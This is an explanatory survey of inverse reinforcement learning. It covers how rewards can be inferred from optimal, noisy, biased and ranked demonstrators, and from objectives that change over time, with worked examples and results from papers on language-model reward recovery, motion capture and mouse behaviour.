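Experts who always choose the best action are harder to learn from, because each environment yields only inequalities. According to Cao and colleagues, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) and *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) show that observing the expert in suitably chosen environments can determine a state-only reward up to scale and a constant. For example, suppose the rewards of states A and B are set to 0 and 1, and the reward of C lies somewhere in between. In each environment, the expert has two actions. The first leads to C for ever, and the second leads to B for ever with probability $p$ and to A for ever otherwise. An optimal expert chooses the second exactly when $p$ exceeds the reward of C. If each new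 $p$ halves the remaining range, ten environments locate that reward to within a thousandth.

In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Rolland and colleagues show that the condition for learning the reward from several entropy-regularised experts stays the same if a different smooth penalty replaces entropy. The condition does not extend to experts who always take the best action, or who do so apart from occasional random choices, because their behaviour doesn't show how much worse the other actions are.

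A learned reward can sometimes transfer even when it is not fully determined. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that environments with linearly independent transition matrices guarantee such transfer. A player's exact reward in a game may also be undetermined. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that one fixed pair of policies may not be enough to identify it, and aims instead for a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses to the other player.

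### The reward behind a language model

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model scores the responses. The objective usually includes a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. If training reaches the optimum, the reward for response $o$ to prompt $p$ is

$$R(p,o) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_E(o\mid p)}{\pi_0(o\mid p)} + c(p),$$

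where $\pi_E$ is the trained model and $\pi_0$ the original one. This is the formula of Cao and colleagues for a task with a single step, with a penalty for leaving $\pi_0$ in place of the entropy bonus. The prompt is the state, there is no next state, and the ambiguity shrinks to an unknown amount $c(p)$ for each prompt. The responses don't reveal, for example, whether the reward model scored answers to medical questions higher on the whole than jokes.

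*IR$^3$* (2026) estimates the logarithm in this formula by training a separate network to identify which of several responses came from the trained model, when the rest came from the original model. The paper acknowledges that other rewards could produce the same trained model.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) measured how much recovered rewards can differ. They trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, then looked for a reward that scored the trained model's responses above the original's by a margin. They saved the reward model after each of 60 rounds of training. For the smaller language model, eight of these saved versions separated toxic from non-toxic text about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly rewarded harmless text. The researchers see this variety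 as a strength because a user can choose the version that suits the task. But all 60 versions came from the same training run, so some of the differences may reflect unfinished training rather than true ambiguity.

The recovered rewards were good enough for imitation. Training the original models on them gave the following percentages of toxic outputs, averaged over 15 runs.

| Model | Before training | Trained with the true reward | Trained with the recovered reward |
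|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

This agrees with the results of Skalse and colleagues, since the new training repeated the task that produced the data. It is weak evidence that the researchers had found the original reward.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single estimate. The reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, and the learner updates a bell-shaped distribution over the weights in rounds. Bou and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity by the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, which for their distribution is the sum of the log variances. They also flag prompts on which plausible rewards disagree, and report that training with the average reward reduced toxicity about as much as training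 with the true reward did.

The determinant of the covariance matrix can fall even when the data do not constrain one of the weights. With two weights, if the variance of one falls by a factor of 100, the natural log of the determinant falls by 4.6, even if the other weight is as uncertain as before. An auditor should therefore check the variance in each direction separately. The distribution also covers only rewards that are linear in the chosen features, so it can become narrow around a wrong answer.

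*Learning from Failures* (2025) tries to reduce the ambiguity by focusing on response pairs that the reward model gets wrong. Harder examples can help where the data were uninformative, but no comparison between two responses to the same prompt can determine $c(p)$.

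## Experts who are not optimal

The two-room agent heads for B on 71% of steps and takes the worse action on the other 29%. To learn from such an agent, the learner needs a model of how a reward leads to behaviour, including mistakes, because it will infer the wrong reward if it explains the mistakes incorrectly. The cart's equations use the simplest model, in which the expert makes no mistakes.

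### Models of the expert

| Model | How the expert chooses | Explanation of a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | always a best action | none possible |
| Boltzmann-rational | better actions more often | an accident, rarer when it costs more |
| Entropy-regularised | the same, allowing for its own later randomness | an accident, or a taste for variety |
| Optimal given noisy perception | the best action for what the expert believes | a misjudged situation |
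| Systematically biased | the best action by a distorted calculation | the same distortion every time |

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) observe that most algorithms assume an optimal, Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised expert. With enough data, a learner can average out the expert's random errors, but not systematic biases.

The usual models discount rewards by a fixed factor per step, but a large body of behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically. Suppose a person values a reward $r$ that is $t$ days away at $r/(1+t)$. Offered 10 today or 15 tomorrow, the person values them at 10 and 7.5 and takes the 10. If both rewards are a further 30 days away, the values are 0.32 and 0.47, and the same person prefers to wait for the 15. No fixed discount factor produces both choices, because the first requires a daily factor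 below two thirds and the second a factor above it. A Boltzmann learner with a fixed discount factor therefore has to attribute one of the choices to noise, even if the person makes it every time.

### Consistency and scale

The Boltzmann model multiplies every action value $Q^*$ by a number $\beta$ that measures the expert's consistency. Doubling every reward doubles every $Q^*$, so behaviour depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the reward. The agent that heads for B 71% of the time could have $\beta = 1$ and a reward of 1 per step in B, or $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward of 10. Both pairs of values produce the same behaviour, so no amount of data can tell us whether the agent is careless with strong preferences or careful with weak ones.

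This hardly matters for planning. Skalse and Abate prove that a Boltzmann learner with the wrong $\beta$ still ranks all policies correctly, as does a learner with the wrong entropy weight for an entropy-regularised expert. It does matter for comparing people. If the learner assumes that two people share a reward, and their log-odds for B are 0.9 and 0.45, it can infer that the first is twice as consistent as the second. Without that assumption, the second might be just as consistent but care half as much.

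The theorem also requires $\beta$ to be the same in every state. For example, a driver who pays less attention at night will seem to care less about what happens then.

### When the expert cannot see clearly

The expert's senses are noisy, like the learner's sensors discussed in an earlier section, and a sensible expert takes this into account. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (Straub, Schultheis and colleagues, 2023) shows how to infer the expert's costs and perceptual noise together.

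In one model, the expert receives a noisy observation at each step, updates a belief about the state and acts on that belief. The learner sees only the states, not the observations, beliefs or control inputs. This makes the likelihood hard to compute, because the hidden belief depends on everything that happened before. But the state and the belief together form a system whose next step depends only on the present one, so the learner can compute the likelihood step by step.

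1. Keep a probability distribution over what the expert might currently believe, given the states so far.
2. Use the candidate costs and noise levels to predict the next state and the next belief.
3. Record how probable the observed next state was under this prediction.
4. Use the observed state to update the distribution over beliefs, and repeat.

The learner multiplies the recorded probabilities to get the likelihood, then maximises it by following its gradient. To keep the calculation short, Straub and colleagues linearise the system around the recorded trajectory and treat all distributions as Gaussian.

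Their clearest test takes place in a room with a light at horizontal position 5. The agent's measurement of its own position $x$ is

$$y_t = x_t + \sigma\,|x_{t,1} - 5|\,w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is random noise, so the agent sees better near the light. Its cost is

$$(x_T - p)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Big[\tfrac12 u_t^2 + c\,(x_{t,1}-5)^2\Big].$$

The agent has to end at the target $p$ and is penalized for effort and, if $c$ is positive, for being away from the light. The simulated agent had $c = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.2$. It walked to the light first, determined its own position and then went to the target. The method recovered parameter values close to the true ones from 100 such trajectories. An entropy-based method that ignores the agent's uncertainty found the target but wrongly inferred that the agent was penalized for being away from the light.

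That mistake would matter once someone turned on the ceiling lamp, because an agent that needed the light to see would then go straight to the target, while an agent that liked the light would still make the detour.

In four other simulated tasks, Straub and colleagues estimated two costs and two noise levels for each of 100 random settings. The table gives the median error relative to the true value.

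| Task | With a model of the expert's beliefs | Entropy-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with an arm | 11% | 93% |
| Walking to a target | 31% | 199% |
| Pendulum | 12% | 221% |
| Cart and pole | 41% | 382% |

The entropy-based method has no model of noisy perception, so some of its error comes from quantities it wasn't designed to estimate. The simulated agents planned with the same approximations as the learner, but real people may not. The learner would probably fail for an expert who thinks two distinct possibilities are likely, since one Gaussian can't describe that belief. To use a segment, the learner would also need the task's end time and a rough estimate of what the expert believed when the segment began.

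### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Noisy perception is one reason an expert may choose badly. A learner that doesn't know the reason has to infer both the reward and how the expert pursues it from the same behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this is impossible without further assumptions.

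A planner $p$ describes how the expert turns a reward into behaviour. It can be any function that takes a reward $R$ and returns a policy. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. For any policy $\pi$, every reward is part of a compatible pair, because some planner returns $\pi$ whatever the reward. For example, the following pairs are all compatible with the policy of going from A to B and staying there.

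| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| maximises long-term reward | 1 for each step in B |
| minimises long-term reward | −1 for each step in B |
| maximises only the immediate reward | 1 for moving in A or staying in B, otherwise 0 |
| follows a fixed habit | 0 everywhere |

The reward for the short-sighted planner is the same as Lazzati and Metelli's centroid for an optimal expert.

Potential shaping also left many rewards compatible with one policy, but the learner could reduce that ambiguity by watching the agent in a new environment. That doesn't work here, because an agent that minimises $-R$ behaves exactly like one that maximises $R$, even after someone swaps the wires on the agent's buttons.

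Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to a learner that acts on the agent's behalf. Whatever policy the learner follows, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss. The learner can't exclude that reward, because the agent's behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward.

### Why simplicity does not help

The explanation that the agent hates B and tries to do as badly as possible seems contrived. Scientists usually reject such explanations by preferring simple ones, so Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether preferring simplicity would pick out the right pair. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

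1. Anyone who has a compatible planner and reward can compute the policy by applying one to the other. The policy is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.
2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into the habit pair or the short-sighted pair. These degenerate pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible.
3. Two minus signs turn any pair into its opposite, so the true reward and its negative have almost the same complexity.
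4. A realistic pair has to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes and how serious they are. The policy doesn't contain this information, so the realistic pair is more complex than the degenerate ones.

The first three steps hold in any programming language that can express these operations briefly. One could design a language in which the right answer has the shortest program, but this would require knowing the answer. The fourth step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence about human judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to reproduce such details. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, and people sometimes disagree with their own earlier answers.

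Other definitions of simplicity don't solve the problem. Counting running time as part of complexity still leaves degenerate pairs near the minimum. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the habit pair, and limiting only the planner's favours the short-sighted one. Requiring the reward and planner to be equally complex excludes both pairs, but a learner could then use the habit explanation in some states and the short-sighted one in others.

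### What extra assumptions achieve

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring preferences, but argue that the learner needs what they call normative assumptions, which define what counts as a mistake and can't come from observation. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants.

The easiest assumption is that the expert takes the best action more often than any other. This rules out an agent that minimises its reward, and it is reasonable for a driver choosing the quickest way to work. But it also treats every regular mistake as a preference. If someone plans every evening to get up at six and presses snooze every morning, the assumption implies that they prefer to sleep in.

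Another option is to learn the planner in tasks where the reward is known. Suppose someone pays the two-room agent to be in A. If the agent then goes to A, it isn't following a fixed habit or minimising its reward. The learner can then use this planner to interpret behaviour in tasks where the reward is unknown. This only works if the agent wants the payment and makes the same kinds of mistakes in both kinds of task. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner and reward in two steps in 2019 and met serious practical difficulties.

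Researchers have also built specific biases into models of the expert by hand, including hyperbolic discounting and attitudes to risk. Chan and colleagues found in 2021, according to Skalse and Abate, that wrong models of the expert can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that more accurate models reduce these errors. This is good evidence that realism helps, but someone still has to decide which patterns of behavior are biases.

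Evidence from inside the agent might settle some cases. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably doesn't have those cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that he has them. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code to check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. They would have to know what the program's variables stand for, and the equivalent is far harder to work out for a brain.

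The choice of planner even affects what counts as manipulation. Suppose people buy a product after seeing an advertisement. Their purchases fit both the assumption that they are still rational and the assumption that the advertisement overrode their judgement. Under the first assumption, the learner infers that they want the product, but under the second it can infer that they don't.

### How far a wrong model misleads

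Every practical model of a person is somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. In 2022 Skalse and Abate studied when a learner with the wrong model still infers a reward with exactly the same optimal policies as the true one.

The Boltzmann model gives the right optimal policies for any expert who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the exact probabilities. A learner that assumes an optimal expert has no such guarantee if that assumption is wrong in any way.

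Entropy-regularised experts don't always meet this condition. Suppose one road leads to a single route worth 1, and another leads to two routes worth 0.5 each. An entropy-regularised driver with an entropy weight of 1 takes the second road 55% of the time because it offers more routes. A Boltzmann learner would conclude that the second road is better.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to what Skalse and Abate supposed in 2022.

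The later analysis measures the distance between two rewards as a number from 0 to 1. It first removes differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, such as shaping and scale. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

As in the two-room example, a shaped reward that is harmless at one discount factor can produce the wrong plan at another. The distortion grows with the potential, so if the potential is large enough, even a tiny error in the discount factor can lead to the wrong plan. Skalse and Abate prove that with any error in the discount factor, the learner has no guarantee of a distance below 0.5.

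Wrong assumptions about the dynamics have the same effect. Suppose an agent that tries to step right on a slippery floor lands straight to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each landing place. Another gives −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for each of the others. Both average 1, so the agent behaves the same under either. On a dry floor, the agent would always land straight to the right and receive 1 under the first function and −1 under the second. A learner that wrongly believes the floor is dry infers the same reward function in both cases, so it must be badly wrong in at least one of them.

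Small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the sign of the inferred reward. With $\beta = 1$, the agent heads for B 50.2% of the time if the reward in B is 0.01 per step, and 49.8% of the time if it is −0.01. Being this close to indifference does not show that the agent has little at stake. Its behaviour could equally come from a very inconsistent agent with a reward of 1, because consistency and the scale of the reward cannot be inferred separately.

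These results describe worst cases, which use rewards that a sensible learner might exclude. Suppose the reward in the two rooms depends only on the room, and the learner uses a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9. It then infers that B is worth 1.011 more than A instead of 1, an error of about 1%. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward satisfies the restriction. The results therefore show that an accurate model of the expert is not enough to guarantee a small error when the learner allows every possible reward, but they don't show that typical errors are large.

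A learner can also be wrong about which options the expert had. A driver who takes a slow road because the fast one is closed will seem to prefer the slow road if the learner assumes both were open. Skalse and Abate cite 2020 work by Freedman and colleagues that found such errors can be catastrophic.

### Learning from ranked attempts

Instead of modelling why people make mistakes, a learner can ask someone which attempts were better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) developed this idea in *Extrapolating beyond suboptimal demonstrations via inverse reinforcement learning from observations*. Their method, T-REX, takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best and trains a reward on short snippets of them. If $r(\tau)$ is the total reward of a trajectory, the model gives

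$$P(\tau_j \text{ is better than } \tau_i) = \frac{e^{r(\tau_j)}}{e^{r(\tau_i)}+e^{r(\tau_j)}}.$$

The learned reward can lead to better behaviour than any demonstration. Suppose a learner sees commutes of 14, 13 and 12 minutes, ranked from worst to best. It can infer that shorter is better and then find a 10-minute route that nobody demonstrated. It can also extrapolate wrongly. If the faster trips used more motorway, the learner might reward motorway use.

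A follow-up method, D-REX, generates the rankings without human judgement. It copies the demonstrator's policy, adds increasing amounts of random noise and ranks the noisier attempts lower, on the assumption that the demonstrator is better than chance.

Other researchers combine comparisons with demonstrations. Kim and colleagues mention 2018 work on Atari games that did this, and a 2023 method that treats learning from expert demonstrations and stored preferences as a game between a reward and a policy. But a ranking helps little when demonstrators are equally good overall and excel at different things.

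### One constraint per demonstrator

Kim and colleagues, writing in May 2026, ask for a different kind of information. Each demonstrator $k$ comes with a declared bound $\varepsilon_k$ on how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. The learner keeps every reward $r$ that satisfies

$$\max_{d}\; r\cdot d \;-\; r\cdot d_k \;\le\; \varepsilon_k \qquad \text{for every } k,$$

where $d_k$ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure and the maximum is over the occupancy measures of all policies. In the linear description of the feasible reward set from the previous section, this replaces the equation for an optimal expert with one inequality per demonstrator. A single function $v$ serves them all, because the best achievable value depends on the reward and not on who is demonstrating.

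Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two options and picks the first 90% of the time. Rewards are nonnegative and add up to 1, and the true reward is 1 for the first option and 0 for the second. The person therefore loses 0.1 per choice on average, and the learner is given 0.1 as an upper bound on this loss. Let $u$ be the reward of the first option minus that of the second. The average loss is $0.1u$ if $u$ is positive and $0.9|u|$ if it is negative, so the bound allows every $u$ from −0.11 to 1. If another person picks the first option 95% of the time and has a bound of 0.05, the lower limit rises to −0.05.

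New demonstrators can only shrink the set, and the order in which they arrive makes no difference. A new demonstrator shrinks it strictly exactly when some remaining reward would make that person's loss exceed the declared bound. This can be hard to check, so Kim and colleagues give a simpler sufficient condition. If earlier demonstrators visited $N$ state-action pairs, and the new one spends a fraction $\alpha$ of its discounted time outside them, the set shrinks whenever

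$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} < \frac{\alpha}{N}.$$

With 50 visited pairs and a new fraction of 0.2, the bound must be below 0.004. The proof constructs a reward of 1/50 for each visited pair and 0 for every other pair. All earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, so the reward is in the set. The new demonstrator spends a fifth of its time on pairs with no reward, so it loses $0.2/50 = 0.004$. A declared bound below 0.004 therefore excludes this reward. The condition is less strict than it looks, because the best possible score under this reward is only 0.02, so the permitted loss can be up to 20% of that score.

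The occupancy measure describes behaviour from the start of the task onwards, so a learner with only segments from the middle would first have to estimate the rest.

### Recovery without an optimal demonstrator

Kim and colleagues also ask whether imperfect demonstrators can replace an optimal one. They measure the gap between the two by the largest loss that the truly optimal policy $d^*$ has under any reward remaining in the set. Both of their theorems assume that the declared bounds are high enough to keep the target rewards in that set.

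According to one theorem, the gap is at most

$$\min_{(d,\varepsilon)}\;\big\{\|d-d^*\|_1+\varepsilon\big\},$$

where $d$ is any weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancy measures and $\varepsilon$ the same average of their bounds. For the person who is right 90% of the time, this gives $0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3$, while the actual gap is 0.11. Good demonstrators with honest bounds are therefore enough. Averaging helps less than it might seem, because no mixture of other policies reproduces a deterministic optimal policy.

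The other theorem doesn't need anyone to be close to optimal. Take any wrong reward $\tilde r$, under which the optimal policy loses more than $\delta$. There must be a reward $r'$ that makes the optimal policy optimal, and a demonstrator $k$, such that

$$(\tilde r-r')\cdot(d^*-d_k)>0$$

and the demonstrator's loss under $r'$ is between $\varepsilon_k-\delta$ and $\varepsilon_k$. The demonstrator's loss under $\tilde r$ is then the sum of three terms: the optimal policy's loss under $\tilde r$, the quantity above, and the demonstrator's loss under $r'$. This sum exceeds $\delta+0+\varepsilon_k-\delta=\varepsilon_k$, so the constraint excludes $\tilde r$. If every wrong reward meets this condition, the gap is at most $\delta$. For $\delta$ above zero, a finite number of demonstrators is enough if the condition also holds for losses of exactly $\delta$.

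Kim and colleagues describe this as a requirement for sufficient coverage, but showing every correct action at least once isn't enough. Suppose there are two equally common tasks, each with a right and a wrong answer. One demonstrator gets only the first task right, and another gets only the second right. If each right answer is worth 0.5, both demonstrators average 0.25 when the maximum is 0.5, so the exact bound on each one's shortfall is 0.25. If each wrong answer is worth 0.5 instead, both demonstrators still average 0.25, so this reversed reward also stays in the set. The learner therefore can't distinguish the true reward from the reversed one, even though the data include every right answer and the bounds are exact.

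The set also always contains the constant reward, which makes every policy optimal. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward that maximises the difference in score between the average demonstrator and a baseline policy known to be worse. In the example with two tasks, a baseline that always answers wrongly leads to the true reward being chosen over the reversed one, because the demonstrators score 0.25 above the baseline under the true reward and 0.25 below it under the reversed one. A baseline that guesses at random doesn't distinguish the two rewards, because its score equals the demonstrators' average under both.

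When comparisons are available, the learner can also require one demonstrator to beat another by at least a stated amount. If Ana beats Ben by at least 0.02 and Ben beats Carl by at least 0.03, the best and worst policies must differ by at least 0.05, which rules out a constant reward.

### Where other methods fail

To show the advantage of separate constraints, Kim and colleagues construct cases in which two rival methods fail. In the case for maximum entropy, one demonstrator picks the better of two options 99% of the time and ten always pick the worse one. With $\beta = 1$ for everyone, the most likely reward function assigns all the reward to the worse option, because the ten demonstrators outweigh the one. Separate constraints with bounds of 0.01 for the good demonstrator and 1 for the others limit the error to about 0.01. Lowering $\beta$ for the bad demonstrators would reduce their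 influence, but with any $\beta$ above zero, enough of them can still outweigh the good one.

The counterexample to learning from rankings has three options. A demonstrator who chooses the best option is ranked above one who chooses the worst, and so are two demonstrators who mostly choose the middle option. The ranking method then gives all the reward to the middle option, because it is on the winning side of more comparisons. This objection to rankings is weaker than it seems, because the rankings omit that the best demonstrator beats the middling ones, while the constraint method is given a bound of zero, which specifies that the best demonstrator is optimal.

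The first experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that offer shortcuts. In one version, each new simulated demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other version, each demonstrator knew only one portal. The table shows the optimal policy's average loss under the learned reward on 20 random maps.

| | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
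|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge, constraints | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing knowledge, maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each, constraints | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each, maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The improvement with one portal each is impressive, since no demonstrator was close to optimal. The simple condition for shrinkage can't explain it, because every demonstrator had a declared bound of 0.1, and $\alpha/N$ exceeds 0.1 only if the earlier demonstrators visited fewer than ten state-action pairs. The learner's knowledge of the grid and the choice of a reward that beats the baseline probably explain much of the improvement.

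The second experiment trained a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score solutions to arithmetic questions that need one to five calls to calculation tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The experiment measured how often the model scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool. With constraints, it did so 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

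In this comparison, the constraint method had a baseline solution with "unknown" for every tool, which gave it direct evidence that "unknown" was bad. The maximum-entropy method learned only from the demonstrators, and most of their answers contained that word. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the difference came from the constraints.

### Where the bounds would come from

All of these guarantees depend on numbers that someone has to supply. A demonstrator's loss is measured in units of the reward that the learner is trying to find, so an exact bound on the loss seems to require already knowing that reward. Sometimes, though, an overall score is available even when nobody knows what produces it. For example, a hospital might know that a surgeon's results are within 2% of the best without knowing how the surgeon weighs speed against risk. The score is useful only if it measures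 what the surgeon is trying to achieve.

When the bounds are unknown, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge may happen, they suggest starting with generous ones and gradually reducing them while checking both performance on separate data and how badly the learned reward violates the constraints. The example of the person who picks the better option 90% of the time shows what happens if the learner reduces the bounds too far.

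| Declared bound | Values of $u$ that remain (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.22 to 1 |
| 0.1, the true loss | −0.11 to 1 |
| 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 only |

A bound of 0.05 is too low, so it excludes the true reward, and the learner concludes that the difference between the options is at most half its real size. With a bound of 0, the learner concludes that the person doesn't care which option they get. A bound that is too high keeps the true reward in the set, along with some wrong ones.

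The constraints don't show this mistake, because the constant reward satisfies every bound and so the set never becomes empty, however badly someone has overrated the demonstrators. Requiring differences between demonstrators provides a partial check, because it excludes the constant reward and can conflict with bounds that are too low. Each bound also describes one fixed policy, so a person who improves with practice would need a new bound as their behaviour changes.

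## Objectives that change over time

People can change what they want as well as how well they pursue it. Segments from before and after such a change no longer constrain the same weights. Suppose the learner has two steps of the cart from Monday, when $q/r$ was 1, and two from Friday, when it was 4. Both runs start at a distance of 1, and they give

$$0.382\,q = 0.382\,r, \qquad 0.172\,q = 0.686\,r.$$

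No positive weights satisfy both equations. Least squares with $r = 1$ gives $q = 1.50$, which is wrong for both days. A cart with this ratio would cover 69% of the remaining distance at each step, while the real cart covered 62% on Monday and 83% on Friday. Adding more recordings from both days in equal numbers would not change the estimate.

The compromise also depends on factors unrelated to the objective, such as the distance at which a run starts. If Friday's run had started at a distance of 10, its equation would have had ten times the influence on each residual, and the estimate would have been 3.86. The residual shows that there is a conflict but doesn't identify its cause.

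### How much change to allow

Fitting separate weights at every moment removes the conflict but loses most of the information about them. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* shows that when the reward can change at every step, the learner has one free number per state at each step, instead of one per state overall. The learner therefore has to assume something about how objectives change.

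The paper assumes as few reward switches as possible. Its algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, where no future reward remains. It extends each interval for as long as one constant reward can explain the expert's policy there, then starts a new one. This finds the minimum number of switches in polynomial time. Because each interval extends as far back as it can, the reported switches can come earlier than the real ones. The algorithm also needs the expert's action probabilities at every time step, which usually means watching the same task, with the same switches, many times.

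### A moving window

*Inverse Optimal Control for Multiphase Cost Functions* (Jin, Kulić and colleagues, 2019) recovers the cost weights from only one trajectory. It assumes that the trajectory consists of phases, each with its own constant weights and each long enough to determine them.

1. Start a window at step $t$ and lengthen it until the rank test on the recovery matrix shows that the data determine the weights.
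2. Record these weights as the estimate for step $t$.
3. If no window up to a maximum length passes the test, keep the estimate from step $t-1$.
4. Move the start to step $t+1$ and repeat.

A jump in the recorded weights marks a phase change.

A window that spans a change in the objective can give a misleading estimate. Suppose the cart's ratio switches from 1 to 4 after step 3, and the expert did not expect the switch. The last input before the switch is $u_3 = -0.090$, which takes the cart to $x_3 = 0.056$, and the next is $u_4 = -0.046$. The learner gets $0.056\,q = 0.044\,r$ from these two steps, or $q/r = 0.79$, which is below both true values. Jin and colleagues call this a degenerate recovery, because the window passes the rank test with data from two phases.

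Adding one more step to the window reveals the problem, because steps 4 and 5 give a ratio of 4 and no single ratio fits all three steps. In practice, the algorithm would start every window on the cart with at least three steps, one more than the theoretical minimum. It therefore keeps the old ratio until the window starts at step 4, then finds the new one.

Longer windows still allow degenerate recoveries in some systems. With perfect data, these recoveries can make a change appear too early but never too late. Running the windows backwards reverses this error, so the two passes together bracket the change. The backward pass needs the later data first, so it is unsuitable for learning during the motion.

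### Short windows and long ones

Jin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated two-link arm that made three movements of 1,000 steps each. The features were the squared torques at the two joints, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 in the first phase, 0.5 and 0.5 in the second, and 0.2 and 0.8 in the third. Without added noise, the average estimates were within about 0.001 of these values. The table shows the results with noise. The last column is for an earlier method that uses a fixed window of 950 steps and ignores the costate at the window's end.

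| Noise level | Average window, steps | Error in the weights | Changes found at (true: 1000, 2000) | Error with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 145 | 0.0019 | 1004, 2000 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 236 | 0.0016 | 1004, 2000 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 555 | 0.0014 | 1004, 2002 | 0.18 |

A short window gives noisy weights because it has little data to average, but a long one is more likely to contain a change in the objective. At the highest noise level, the average window was longer than half a phase, so a window of that length would have run past the end of the phase from many starting points. The error stayed low because the algorithm carried the previous weights forward, which is correct until the phase ends.

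Carrying weights forward works less well when a phase is shorter than the window needed to estimate its weights, because the learner never estimates them and may miss the phase altogether. During a live task, long windows also delay new estimates until the learner has observed enough of the new phase, which may be nearly over by then.

Irrelevant features lengthen the window here too, from 236 steps to 506 when the feature list grew from two to six. A fixed window has the same trade-off, but its length can't adapt. In these tests, a longer fixed window made the weights more accurate but could blur the timing of the changes.

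### Squats

The same paper applied the method to six people who each did 15 squats in front of motion-capture cameras. The features were joint acceleration, jerk and power. During a squat, acceleration had a weight of about 0.98 out of 1. Between squats, near the standing position, its weight fell to between 0.61 and 0.73, and power accounted for most of the rest.

The researchers classified each moment as part of a squat if the weight on acceleration was above 0.9. Accuracy averaged 96% across the six people (ranging from 90% to 100%), compared with 82% for the fixed-window method.

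This is good evidence that the recovered weights change when the movement does, but weaker evidence that they describe what people were minimising. Nobody knows the true weights, and the three features fitted well enough only for a rank threshold of 6 instead of 100. By the paper's own rule, the maximum window should have been longer than any phase, but it was 0.6 seconds and one of the squats lasted about 2.2 seconds. As a further check, Jin and colleagues solved the forward problem with the recovered weights for one squat, and the result followed the real movement closely.

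### Drifting rewards

Thirst and tiredness usually build up gradually. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, model this with a few fixed "goal maps" whose weights drift:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s), \qquad \alpha_{k,t} = \alpha_{k,t-1} + \text{a small random change}.$$

Each map $u_k$ gives a reward for every place, and $\alpha_{k,t}$ is its weight at time $t$. For a maze with 127 places, 20 time steps and two maps, the learner estimates 294 numbers instead of the 2,540 needed for a separate reward at every place and time step. The random-walk prior also penalizes sudden jumps in the weights, so data from nearby times influence each weight more than data from distant times.

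Ashwood and colleagues used recordings of mice that explored such a maze in the dark for seven hours. For thirsty mice, the method found one map with a high reward at the water port and another with a high reward at the entrance, their home. The water port was more rewarding at first, but home became more rewarding after about six seconds. For mice that weren't thirsty and had no water port, the method found a home map and an "explore" map that rewarded much of the maze but not the entrance. Both models predicted unseen runs much better than models with a fixed reward.

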